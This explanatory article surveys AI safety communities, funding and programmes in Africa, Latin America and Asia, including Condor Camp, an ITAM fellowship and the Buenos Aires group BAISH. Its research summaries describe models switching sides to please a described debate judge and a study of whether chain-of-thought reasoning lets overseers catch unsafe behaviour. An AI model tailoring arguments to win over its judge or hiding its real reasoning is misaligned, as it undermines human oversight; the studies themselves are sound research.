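# AI safety research and communities in the Global South

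## What AI safety and the Global South mean here, and where safety researchers work

AI safety is research and policy work intended to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most AI safety organisations are in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford. Over the past few years, students and researchers in Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia have started their own groups, courses and research programmes, some of which have already closed. Few people are involved, and the number varies considerably with the definition of AI safety.

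### Two senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system or someone using one to kill on a large scale. One example is testing whether a chatbot could help a novice build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help.

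In its broad sense, AI safety covers any serious harm from AI, including discrimination, surveillance, exclusion and job loss. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a bank that checks whether its credit-scoring model turns down some demographic groups more often than others, or makes more mistakes about them, and corrects the model before using it. The report calls all this "responsible AI" and lists "safety" as one of fourteen headings under it, so the vocabulary is unsettled.

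The boundary between the narrow and broad senses of AI safety also varies from one publication to the next. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of what AI can do, dropping the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms covered in 2025. They kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which a strict version of the narrow sense might also exclude. A white paper on the University of Cape Town's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* page takes a broader view, covering risks including election deepfakes, surveillance, online gender-based violence, lost outsourcing jobs and electronic waste.

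A researcher in Nairobi who studies deepfakes in elections would count as a safety researcher by the Cape Town list, but probably not by a list based on human extinction. Any count of "safety researchers" in a region therefore depends on the definition used. Researchers dispute which definition should set the agenda, and Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, questions the assumption that countries already agree on what safety is.

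### The Global South

The Global South is a political grouping that only loosely follows geography, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. Here the term means Africa, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. This definition leaves out China, which many others include, and includes Singapore, which is richer per person than Britain. Both choices affect the figures below.

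Some writers prefer "Global Majority" to "Global South". Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation and whose people have been treated as racial minorities. Their term covers a wider area than "Global South" and is based on race as well as wealth.

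The main cases come from Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Kenya and South Africa. Newer groups work in India, Sri Lanka, Vietnam, the Philippines and Singapore, and Nigeria has several at its universities.

### The usual route into the field

Few universities offer a degree in AI safety, so people tend to enter the field through a series of short steps, usually starting with an introductory course. The largest provider that publishes figures is BlueDot Impact, whose online courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Participants read set texts and discuss them in small cohorts.

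The next step is a local group, often at a university, which meets to read papers and hear speakers. Members may then try a research sprint, also called a hackathon. Over a few days, a small team picks a question, runs an experiment or drafts a policy proposal, and submits a short write-up. For many people, this is their first research on the subject.

A fellowship is a much bigger commitment. It is a fixed-term programme that gives a newcomer a mentor, a project and usually a stipend. It often determines who gets a job afterwards, because fellows leave with a publication and a reference from someone employers know. The job may be at an AI company, a non-profit, a university or a government body that tests models. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, took 74 people through its full-time, three-month fellowship that year, with cohorts in two of the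 main hubs, Washington and London.

People take these steps in different orders and skip some. The route doesn't reliably lead to work. BlueDot Impact, reporting on its own courses, says 25 percent of graduates find what it calls impactful roles within six months.

Field-building keeps this route open by recruiting people, training them, introducing them to one another and paying for their time. It is hard to judge because the researchers it trains take time to produce research. A programme can run for two years and spend its grant with alumni as its only result. The largest funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic organisation that until recently was called Open Philanthropy.

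### People and organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post, gives the most detailed estimate of the field's size. It lists every safety organisation its author came across, with a guess at the number of full-time staff at each. The total is about 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Of the well over a hundred organisations listed, most are American or British, a few are Chinese, and none appears to be based in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

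That zero may partly reflect how the count was made. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases its numbers on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output, with the final estimates made by intuition. One commenter noted that the author keeps revising past years upward, and estimated that the technical count was probably too low by 50 to 100 percent, which would put it between 900 and 1,200. The author also said in the comments that they had never come across some organisations a reader named. A search like this is most likely to miss small groups far from the hubs, lone academics and students who do safety work in their spare time. The tables do include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, with 15 staff each, though both work largely on harms in the broad sense. The definition was therefore fairly generous for London and New York, but organisations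 of the same type in Nairobi or São Paulo weren't listed.

Counts by workplace also miss emigration, because they include a Kenyan at Oxford in the British total. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad.

The *International AI Safety Report* shows a similar imbalance. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore all nominated members of its expert panel, which gave technical feedback. The writing team had more than thirty members, but Bengio and colleagues list none of them at an institution in those countries.

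Course participants are a likely source of future safety researchers. BlueDot Impact grew from 400 participants in 2022 to 3,500 in 2024, and more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses. These totals aren't broken down by country, so they don't show how many participants live in the Global South.

### Papers

The *AI safety* page of Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory lists publication counts by country, using a very broad definition of AI safety. It covers articles from 2019 to 2024 and credits a country with an article if at least one author has an affiliation there. The United States has 11,829 articles and China has 6,772. India is fifth with 2,327, close behind Germany and Britain, and its output grew by 1,481 percent over the period. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten.

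Japan ranks tenth, with 931 articles. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa are outside the top ten, so the ranking shows only that each has at most about 930, and any of them could have several hundred.

India's position looks weaker by citations. Its articles average 13 citations each, against 48 for American ones. Some of that gap exists because most Indian articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. But ETO also ranks countries by their number of highly cited articles, which it has elsewhere defined as the top 10 percent from each publication year, so articles are compared only with others of the same age. India has 100 of these, about 4 percent of its output, compared with 14 percent for the United States. Singapore has 165, though it is not among the top ten countries by total articles.

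Probably only a minority of this is AI safety in the narrow sense. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* relies on a machine-learning model trained to pick out anything "in the ballpark" of safety and security, and the model produces some false positives. It also counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, which excludes work that appears only in Spanish or Portuguese.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post, uses a stricter definition. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, based on their titles and abstracts, with fairness and ethics in a separate class. It found 2,328 safety papers from all countries, one more than ETO finds for India alone. The two counts cover different venues and years, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest how much the definition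 of AI safety can change the count.

The conference team published no breakdown by country, and they note that their data exclude workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a student group is likely to publish first. They found Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements of 120 papers and no other philanthropic funder in more than 10. In practice, a new group in any country has very few funders to ask for a grant for narrow-sense research.

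### Local groups

The best evidence on groups is *Communities*, a directory on the volunteer-supported site AISafety.com, which its maintainers last updated on 30 March 2026. The site's lists focus on preventing human extinction from AI, according to its home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*. The directory therefore leans towards the narrow sense of AI safety, although some entries are labelled "partial focus". In *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, Robertson announced a map of the groups, put the number of in-person communities at over 100 and asked readers to report any that were missing.

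By March 2026 the directory had about 150 entries labeled "local", counted by hand. Twenty-five of them, about one in six, were in the Global South as defined above.

| Region | Groups | Very active | Active | Semi-active | No website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Latin America | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| South Asia | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Southeast Asia | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
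| Total | 25 | 6 | 15 | 4 | 9 |

The Bay Area alone has at least six entries, one more than Africa.

An entry in the directory is weak evidence that a group is active. The maintainers assign the label "active" without giving a threshold, such as a number of meetings or members. Nine of the 25 groups, including all three Nigerian ones, have no website, so outsiders can't easily check whether they have met recently. Student groups are also fragile because their organisers graduate. The directory also lists the Latin American Network for AI Safety, an online group meant to connect researchers and policymakers across the region, as "inactive". Only the six "very active" groups look like a safe minimum, and even that relies on the maintainers' word. Most of the groups run reading clubs and introductory courses and are not research teams.

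Sri Lanka AI SGE, in Colombo, also publishes a count. Its *Worldwide AI Safety Community* page lists "77+" communities worldwide, with 12 in Africa and 8 in Latin America. The world total is unreliable. It is about half the number in the AISafety.com directory, and it includes only 18 groups in North America, while the directory has more than 40 in the United States alone. The Latin American figure is close to the directory's nine. The African figure is more than double the directory's five, and the Sri Lankan page names only two of the 12 groups, one in South Africa and one in East Africa. AISafety.com may well have missed some African groups, but the figure of 12 is not usable without names.

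### Can Africa's safety workers be "counted on two hands"?

An organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, helps run courses under the name AI Safety Nigeria. In a 2026 essay, the organiser wrote that the people doing AI safety work in Africa "can be counted on two hands", and that most of them do it alongside another job. The organiser's group is missing from the AISafety.com directory, which confirms that the directory undercounts.

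The claim is believable if it covers only people with a full-time, paid post in narrow-sense safety work. The 2025 staff estimate includes no African organisations, and only one of the five African groups in the directory, AI Safety South Africa, is labelled "very active". Nobody seems to have published a head count for the continent, so "about ten" remains one well-placed person's impression. The claim quickly fails if volunteers are included, since two organisers for each of the five groups would already make ten.

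The essay's own argument makes the figure harder to defend. The organiser mainly argues that work outsiders label "AI for good" is part of AI safety. In the organiser's view, models learn about mental distress and proper behaviour mostly from Western text and annotators and get both wrong for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa or Nigerian Pidgin, which is a failure to align a model with its users' values. The organiser also sees weak regulators as a route to catastrophe, because human oversight can erode slowly where institutions are weak. If all of this work counts as AI safety, then many researchers in Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for African languages and has far more than ten members, count as safety researchers. When readers of the essay replied with the names of research programmes in Nairobi and Cape Town, the organiser agreed that more was going on than outsiders could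 see.

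## Student camps and fellowships in Brazil and Mexico that closed

Latin America's two best-known programmes for newcomers to AI safety have closed. Condor Camp took Brazilian university students away for about a week of teaching, and the AI Futures Fellowship gave early-career researchers eight weeks in a Mexico City office. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's work on catastrophic risk in 2026 lists both as closed. Neither team appears to have published its reasons for stopping, so any explanation has to be inferred from grant records, fundraising appeals and a 2023 essay by one of Condor Camp's organisers.

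### Condor Camp and the three phases

Condor Camp began in about 2022. One of its founders was Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. At first the camp covered existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival, of which AI was only one. Like most such projects at the time, it had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good.

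The organiser's 2023 essay divides the recent history of field-building in poorer countries into three phases. In the growth phase, which lasted until November 2022, money was easy to get, even for experiments in countries with no AI safety community. Organisers usually grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and appealed to the interests of future generations. This appeal was hard to make persuasive where present problems were so pressing. Talking about how a rare disaster affects ordinary life, as COVID had affected schools and hospitals, worked better. Mistakes seemed to matter little, and many of the people running projects had little background in AI.

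The crisis phase began in November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. His money disappeared, and other grantmakers became slower and more cautious. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment by prominent people in the movement did further damage. The organiser had heard of professors in Brazil, India and Mexico warning students, including some who had been to Condor Camp, that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour.

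According to the essay, the crisis hit poorer countries harder because young organisers there more often help pay their families' bills and can't wait months for a grant decision. Some had already taken other work by the time the money arrived.

The mainstream phase started in March 2023. ChatGPT had made AI a popular subject, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had put the dangers of AI in the news. Funders began making grants again, but they expected more of applicants.

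The organiser worried that this new attention would encourage bad outreach. An official who meets an unprepared AI safety group may turn to one of the many other groups lobbying on AI and not come back. The essay therefore advises newcomers to start by teaching a few colleagues, ask for criticism early, and approach policymakers only once they have a track record.

The essay also warns that outreach could supply staff for capabilities research, work to make AI systems more powerful. The organiser had met people who were persuaded by the case for AI safety, left a poorer country for a fellowship and ended up doing capabilities research at an AI company. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and the essay concedes that safety and capabilities research are often hard to tell apart. One reader replied that the worry mattered less now that the technology was out, and got partial agreement.

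### Mexico City in early 2024

Condor Camp was one of the projects that found money again. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a grant of $301,197 in June 2023.

The third camp ran in Mexico City from 10 to 15 February, almost certainly in 2024, and this time the main subject was AI safety. *Condor Camp*, an article from the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), describes masterclasses on alignment and governance, workshops, career panels and office hours with specialists. Students also drafted a project to finish at home. Seven of the 17 places for Brazilians went to students from FGV's School of Applied Mathematics. Two people from earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator.

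Recruitment seems to have relied heavily on Rio de Janeiro. A student group, impactRIO, started there in July 2023 with support from Condor and others. According to *1 year update on impactRIO*, 11 of its organisers and members applied to the camp and five got in, along with six other students the group had reached through wider publicity. If this was the February camp, as the dates suggest, the group had reached 11 of the 17 Brazilians who went. Rio is a sensible place to recruit because at least two schemes pay for gifted students, many of them olympiad medallists from other parts of Brazil, to live there.

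The AI Futures Fellowship was scheduled for the same city in the same weeks. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) introduced it in July 2023 as an eight-week programme for January and February 2024. The host was the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university, though the office was in the La Condesa district.

The fellowship was open to people from any country, and its organisers expected most fellows to be between the end of a first degree and a postdoctoral post. Applicants didn't need experience in machine learning. According to *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship*, each fellow would agree a project with a mentor and normally write a research report. Suggested topics included interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and compute governance (control over the chips used to train models).

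Mentors received $1,000. *Visit Mexico City in January and February* describes their commitment as about an hour a week over the eight weeks, which they could do remotely, so the pay was roughly $125 an hour. The post also offered free desks and weekday lunches to visiting safety researchers, who by default paid for their own travel and housing.

The fellowship was held in Latin America but wasn't specifically for Latin Americans. It brought some people from the main hubs' professional network to Mexico for two months, where people from the region could meet them without going to London or California. The organisers don't appear to have published how many fellows they took or what the fellows did next.

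### What became of Condor's students

Condor published more about its alumni, mainly in a 2024 appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for charitable donations. It reported that 4 percent were in AI safety positions, 23 percent had done some AI safety research, 25 percent were working on community building and 32 percent had shifted towards AI safety careers.

The 4 percent is probably about two people. Three camps with 17 students each would make 51 participants, and the appeal gives two examples: a research assistant at GovAI and a fellow at SPAR, a part-time research programme. Only the research assistant clearly had a job. The low figure is less discouraging given that the camp recruited university students, many of whom would still have been studying.

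Condor followed up with its third group after six months and its second after a year, and 70 percent replied. The other 30 percent may well have had less to report. At the latest camp, 82 percent of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar things without it, but that is their own guess, and impactRIO's members, for example, had other courses and workshops to apply to.

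The most concrete result, though a small one, is that two of the students wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, and got a class on the subject started at FGV in Rio.

### The South African camp

Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp a second grant in 2024, of $652,465, more than twice the first. Its published purpose was again to fund a residential programme for Brazilian students. Later that year Condor also held the camp in South Africa, where it worked with a local group, AI Safety Cape Town.

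In its appeal on Manifund, Condor estimated that the camp would cost about $70,000. It had committed $50,000 and asked donors for $25,000. Donors gave $656, according to the Manifund profile of Condor's director, Carmen Csilla Medina. The camp went ahead in November 2024 with 24 participants. Condor gives total spending as $61,004, but the items it lists add up to about $66,400. The cost per participant was therefore between $2,500 and $2,800.

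Condor asked participants at the beginning and end of the camp what stood between them and a career in AI safety.

| Perceived barrier | Start of camp | End of camp |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 people | 8 people |
| Lack of contacts | 11 people | 9 people |
| Unclear career path | 11 people | 8 people |
| Lack of funding | 5 people | 10 people |

Condor also reports these numbers as percentages, with 15 people as 60 percent and 8 as 32 percent. That implies 25 respondents, one more than the number of participants. A volunteer may have filled in the form, or Condor may have made an arithmetic error, but the difference hardly changes the result.

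The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The students had just spent a week learning about AI safety from people they had got to know, so some would have felt better informed even if the teaching was poor, and some may have wanted to please their hosts. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would have helped, particularly if Condor had followed up with both groups a year later.

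The rise in worry about funding is easier to believe, because no organiser hopes for that answer. The most likely explanation is that participants learned how few grants and paid jobs there are. Condor had budgeted $8,000 for projects after the camp to keep interest from fading, but its published spending doesn't list them.

Participants gave the camp an overall rating of 4.71 out of 5. When Condor asked how it compared with other programmes for talented students, seven people gave it 3 out of 5. Condor reports this as 38.89 percent of responses, so only 18 people answered.

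Participants' later actions are better evidence than their feelings. Eight applied for entry-level positions such as Anthropic's fellowship. All passed the first screening, and two got further. Four participants started an AI safety group at the University of the Witwatersrand and two started one at Stellenbosch. Condor says these were the first at either university. Another two participants (8 percent) worked through the Cape Town group on evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This looks like a reasonable return on about $60,000, though some of these students might have found the Cape Town group anyway.

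### Why they closed, and which warnings came true

The South African camp seems to be the last Condor event with a published record. The fellowship's last documented dates are in early 2024.

The collapse of FTX probably did not cause these two programmes to close. The fellowship's organisers announced it eight months after the exchange collapsed, and Open Philanthropy made both of its grants to Condor at about the same time or later. The 2026 map attributes cancelled outreach across the region's effective altruism community to the collapse, which is consistent with the 2023 essay's account of projects that stalled or ended. Condor continued through that period and then received more money than before.

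The remaining explanations are more ordinary. The 2024 grant may have run out without being renewed, or staff may have left. One team member left during preparations for the South African camp, and Condor relied more on its local partners as a result. No public source establishes why the programmes closed. According to the 2026 map, there was enough interest to start them, but the field was too small to keep them going. That is plausible, but the same explanation would fit almost any closure.

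The 2023 essay was right that funding would return and that projects would focus more on AI. Its warning about instability also looks accurate, since both programmes had closed within about three years.

The evidence on reputation is weaker. In 2024 impactRIO's university objected to the group's existence and temporarily withdrew all support. This could be the kind of distrust the essay warned about, though *1 year update on impactRIO* draws a lesson about bureaucracy from it. The organisers thought they had done everything correctly, but had wrongly assumed that university staff would pass the information on to the right people.

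The warning about capabilities research remains untested because Condor's published outcomes don't include how many alumni went to work on making AI more powerful. The Rio group's experience suggests that students are drawn to such work with or without a safety camp. Its director knew of dozens of talented students already working on AI modelling and capabilities, and found it hard to persuade them to switch to safety research when no professor at the university could supervise it.

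### How much the main funder gave

The 2026 map estimates that Open Philanthropy gave roughly $800,000 for AI safety capacity across the region. This is too low, since the two Condor grants alone total $953,662 and the funder's records show at least three more grants.

Open Philanthropy gave Angela Aristizábal $390,155 for a research programme at ITAM on catastrophic risks from AI. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists $77,000 for research scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires (*AI Safety Argentina*). Open Philanthropy also lists $110,000 for a Spain-based organisation's policy work in the European Union and Latin America (*Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*).

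| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Condor Camp, 2023 | $301,197 |
| Condor Camp, 2024 | $652,465 |
| Research programme at ITAM | $390,155 |
| AI Safety Argentina | $77,000 |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (shared with EU work) | $110,000 |
| Total | $1,530,817 |

A fair estimate is therefore about $1.4 million for Latin America alone, or $1.5 million with the shared grant. Both figures are minimums, because smaller grants may be listed under other headings. They exclude $212,510 that Open Philanthropy gave the Observatorio for AI Risk Explorer, a website that isn't specific to the region.

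The map doesn't itemise its estimate, but the first Condor grant, the ITAM grant and the Observatorio's $110,000 add up to $801,352. Its author may have missed the larger Condor grant.

About 88 percent of the $1.5 million went to the two programmes that have since closed. The total was small for Open Philanthropy, which awarded BlueDot Impact, the online course provider, $25.6 million over three years, about 17 times as much.

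### Depending on one foreign funder

The main danger of relying on a single large funder is that a programme in São Paulo can close because of one decision made in San Francisco. Little other money was available when Condor looked for it in 2024. It asked the public for $25,000 and raised less than 3 percent of that.

Newer groups spread the risk across more funders. Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow* lists $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, $15,000 from BlueDot Impact, $6,000 from Kairos, and support from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A later fellowship in Cape Town had at least three funders and received donated computing time, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. These funders are less independent of each other than they appear, since BlueDot's grants come from an organisation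 that Open Philanthropy funds heavily.

More foreign funders don't make the programmes more legitimate locally. The 2026 map argues that when American philanthropists with ties to effective altruism pay for nearly every safety programme, universities and public bodies have good reason to fear serving someone else's agenda. They then hesitate to host the programmes permanently, which keeps the programmes dependent on the same philanthropists.

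The fellowship had this problem on a small scale. It carried ITAM's name but worked from a separate office, and a critic objected to its location in a gentrified neighbourhood. The organisers replied that visitors from other poor countries who spoke no Spanish could get around easily there, and that they subsidised desks for people who couldn't otherwise have come. These are good reasons for an international programme, but they do little to make the fellowship Mexican.

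The reply to the legitimacy complaint is that no local funder has offered money for this work. The 2026 map covers the national science councils of Argentina, Chile and Mexico and the main research funders in Brazil. All of them support AI research, but none has an identifiable budget for safety. CAF, a Latin American development bank, also helped pay for LatamGPT, a language model trained on regional text, but the model is meant to serve representation and technological independence rather than safety.

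On that evidence, Condor's founders didn't turn down Brazilian money to take American grants, and without those grants there would probably have been no camp after 2023. The reply is a weaker defence of how the programmes spent the money. A grant of $652,465 could have paid for part of a university post, or for someone to spend a year persuading a science council to open a safety budget. Either might have failed, but the camps did little to create local funding that could outlast the grant.

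## Buenos Aires: a student community that publishes research

With Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship closed, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which started in 2024, is probably the largest AI safety group left in Latin America. Its co-founders both studied at the University of Buenos Aires. According to BAISH's *Our Team*, Eitan Sprejer earned his degrees in physics there and Luca De Leo dropped out of a master's in computer science. Unlike Condor's camps, BAISH works with students in their own city, on weekday afternoons, for months at a time.

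In a 2026 funding appeal, BAISH said its WhatsApp community had more than 250 members. That is believable, since its home page lists two chat groups of about 190 and 140 people, which presumably overlap. Attendance at its monthly social events is a better sign of interest, because joining a chat group takes no effort. The events draw 50 to 80 people, about half of them new.

### From a first course to a paid research project

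Students usually start with a 13-week course on Friday afternoons. BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals* describes it as an unofficial, in-person version of BlueDot Impact's online alignment course. Students spend two or three hours on the week's material at home, most of it presumably in English, and then meet for two and a half hours. Nine sessions cover concepts, and four are for a small personal project with a mentor. To get a certificate, a student must attend seven of the nine concept sessions and finish the project. The course takes 60 to 70 hours, roughly twice as long as BlueDot's own courses.

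In BAISH's *AIS Research Workshop*, held every Tuesday, students move from reading research to doing it. They discuss a recent safety paper and rebuild its method in code, which forces them to work out details that a reader can skip. The workshop calls for at least five hours a week, including about three at home. Every other Thursday, members also present papers to one another and post the recordings on YouTube.

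After that, students can enter research sprints, mostly weekend ones run by Apart Research, an organisation that also offers a longer fellowship.

The last step is AISAR (AI Safety Argentina), a scholarship for advanced students and recent graduates. It lasts six months at 20 hours a week and pays $600 a month plus a computing budget, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. The researchers Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé run AISAR, which BAISH calls a "sister project". They pair scholars with established researchers at the university's computer science institute and hold an online seminar. In *Seminario AISAR*, Martinez Suñé (2025) invited a university mailing list to a talk by Nora Ammann of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on a $70 million programme to build AI systems with measurable safety guarantees.

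BAISH doesn't publish how many people have taken all four steps. It has run eight BlueDot cohorts and four other courses for just over 80 people, or about seven per course. It says it has helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes. The places it lists add up to at least 25, so some members took more than one. Eight of the 25 were at ML4Good, which runs short training camps.

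At least five members have gone into full-time AI safety jobs, at employers including Apart Research, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the company Equistamp. BAISH says it was "instrumental" in these placements. Its directors are among the five, so the share of ordinary course graduates who found such a job is lower than five in 80.

### What a scholar costs

AISAR's first round ran in the second half of 2025 with six scholars. Good Ventures lists a $77,000 grant for AISAR in March 2025, which is $12,833 per scholar if all the money went on that round. Six months of stipends at $600 a month come to $3,600 per scholar, or $21,600 in total, which is 28 percent of the grant. The other $55,400 had to cover computing and everything else, and there is no public breakdown of it.

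BAISH has announced a second round for 15 scholars. If the same grant covered both rounds, it would provide $3,667 for each of the 21 scholars, only $67 more than the stipend, so the second round almost certainly needs other funding. Some of the first grant may still have carried over to it, in which case the first-round figure of $12,833 per scholar is too high.

In other ways the figure is too low. It leaves out any mentoring time covered by university salaries, the use of the university's rooms, and the work of the volunteers who taught scholars on the earlier steps. The stipend is modest, at about $7 an hour. A scholar working full-time at the AISAR rate would get $1,200 a month, while BAISH budgets $3,000 a month for a senior full-time organiser in the same city.

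AISAR cost nearly five times as much per person as Condor's South African camp. But each AISAR scholar works about 520 hours, so the grant paid roughly $25 per hour of research, and participants can't produce a paper in a week-long camp.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

The most ambitious paper connected with BAISH is about debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

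*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and measured each model's beliefs before the debates. This design addresses a problem in earlier experiments, which mostly used questions with known answers and treated the model defending the wrong answer as the liar. A model may "believe" the wrong answer, in the sense that it gives that answer consistently, and then it isn't lying when it defends it.

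They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, each of 300 questions five times, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and threw out every one on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

Next, they gave a model a description of a judge whose character clashed with the model's belief and asked which side it wanted to argue. For example, a model that had ranked duty above retribution was told that the judge was vindictive. Each side had three turns in the debate. The actual judge was a smaller Claude model instructed to stay objective and not play the character.

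The models often switched to the side that the described judge would favor, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued in line with their earlier answers. In a separate test, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without knowing which one matched that model's belief. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

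Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support the assumption behind debate, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the judge favored views it already held. The judge picked the same side in about 85 percent of repeated debates on the same question, whoever was arguing. The researchers accept that its prior beliefs probably played a large part, but they didn't measure them. The four debaters also often agreed with one another, for example that obeying the law matters more than keeping a promise. If the judge shared these views, a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and would have won more often without arguing any better. Measuring the judge's beliefs and then looking only at questions where judge and debater disagree would separate the two explanations.

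They had firmer evidence that the judge favoured whoever spoke second when debaters took turns and could see each other's latest argument. This happened in five of the six pairings of models, so debates used for supervision should probably have both sides submit their arguments at the same time. However, none of these debates had a human judge, although the method is meant for human supervision.

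### Predicting preferences from ten judges

When training a language model, developers often use another model as a judge to score its answers, in place of human raters. These judges are unreliable because a small change in their instructions can change the scores. Sprejer's other main paper, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025), tested whether several narrow judges together could predict human preferences better than one judge.

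They took 2,000 questions and answers from a public dataset and had ten judges score every answer, each judge for a single quality such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. To get preferences to predict, they had a language model play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one character picked at random to rate each answer. They then trained two small models to predict that rating from the ten scores.

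One was a neural network. The other, a generalised additive model, is easier to inspect because it fits a separate curve to each judge's score and adds up the results:

predicted rating = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + f₁₀(s₁₀)

Here s₁ is the first judge's score and f₁ is the curve for that judge. If a judge is too generous, its curve can correct for that. The measure of success, R², is the share of the variation in ratings that the prediction accounts for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

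| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
| Neural network | 0.578 |

The neural network's R² is about 16 percent higher than the plain average's. The linear regression achieves over half of that gain, though Sprejer and colleagues describe it as doing little more than rescaling the average. Learning how much weight to give each judge adds only about 0.03 to R².

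Some of the remaining error comes from choosing characters at random, since a child and a chief executive want different answers. When the team used the average rating of all 14 characters as the target, the additive model reached 0.695.

The trained models did have a clear advantage when the team deliberately distorted the judges' scores, for instance by making them all too harsh. The plain average lost up to 40 percent of its R², while the trained models stayed fairly stable. Distorted training ratings did more damage, especially when simulated raters avoided very high and very low scores.

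A language model, not people, produced the ratings that the title calls "human preferences". Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and suggest adding a small set of human ratings. They also call it concerning that the harmlessness score contributed almost nothing to the prediction. This may simply be because few answers in the dataset were harmful, in which case the harmlessness scores would hardly vary and couldn't predict much. All the material was in English, although the four lead authors worked in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil.

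### Where the work appeared, and who did it

BAISH lists seven publications by people connected with it, all from June to November 2025. Only the multi-judge paper has a peer-reviewed venue, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshops review submissions but generally accept smaller and less finished work than the conference itself. The debate paper is listed as a preprint, meaning its authors posted it without peer review.

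The list includes one more preprint, by Sprejer, Arcuschin and three others. It examines whether people could catch unsafe behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer ("faithfulness") and includes enough of it ("verbosity"). The paper measures both.

Three entries came from Apart's weekend sprints, and two of them won prizes. One is a search for ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI, and another fixes weaknesses in tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The seventh entry is Joaquín Machulsky's master's thesis on debate with weak judges, which used a standard set of handwritten digit images.

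Sprejer is an author of all three papers, and De Leo of all three sprint entries. Only the thesis has no co-founder as an author. So far, BAISH's publication record is much better evidence of what these two co-founders and their collaborators can do than of what happens to a typical student who signs up for the Friday course.

That could change, since the first AISAR round finished only around the end of 2025 and papers take time. But even AISAR overlaps with the leadership, since BAISH says Sprejer does full-time research through AISAR and Apart's fellowship.

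### FAIR and LANAIS

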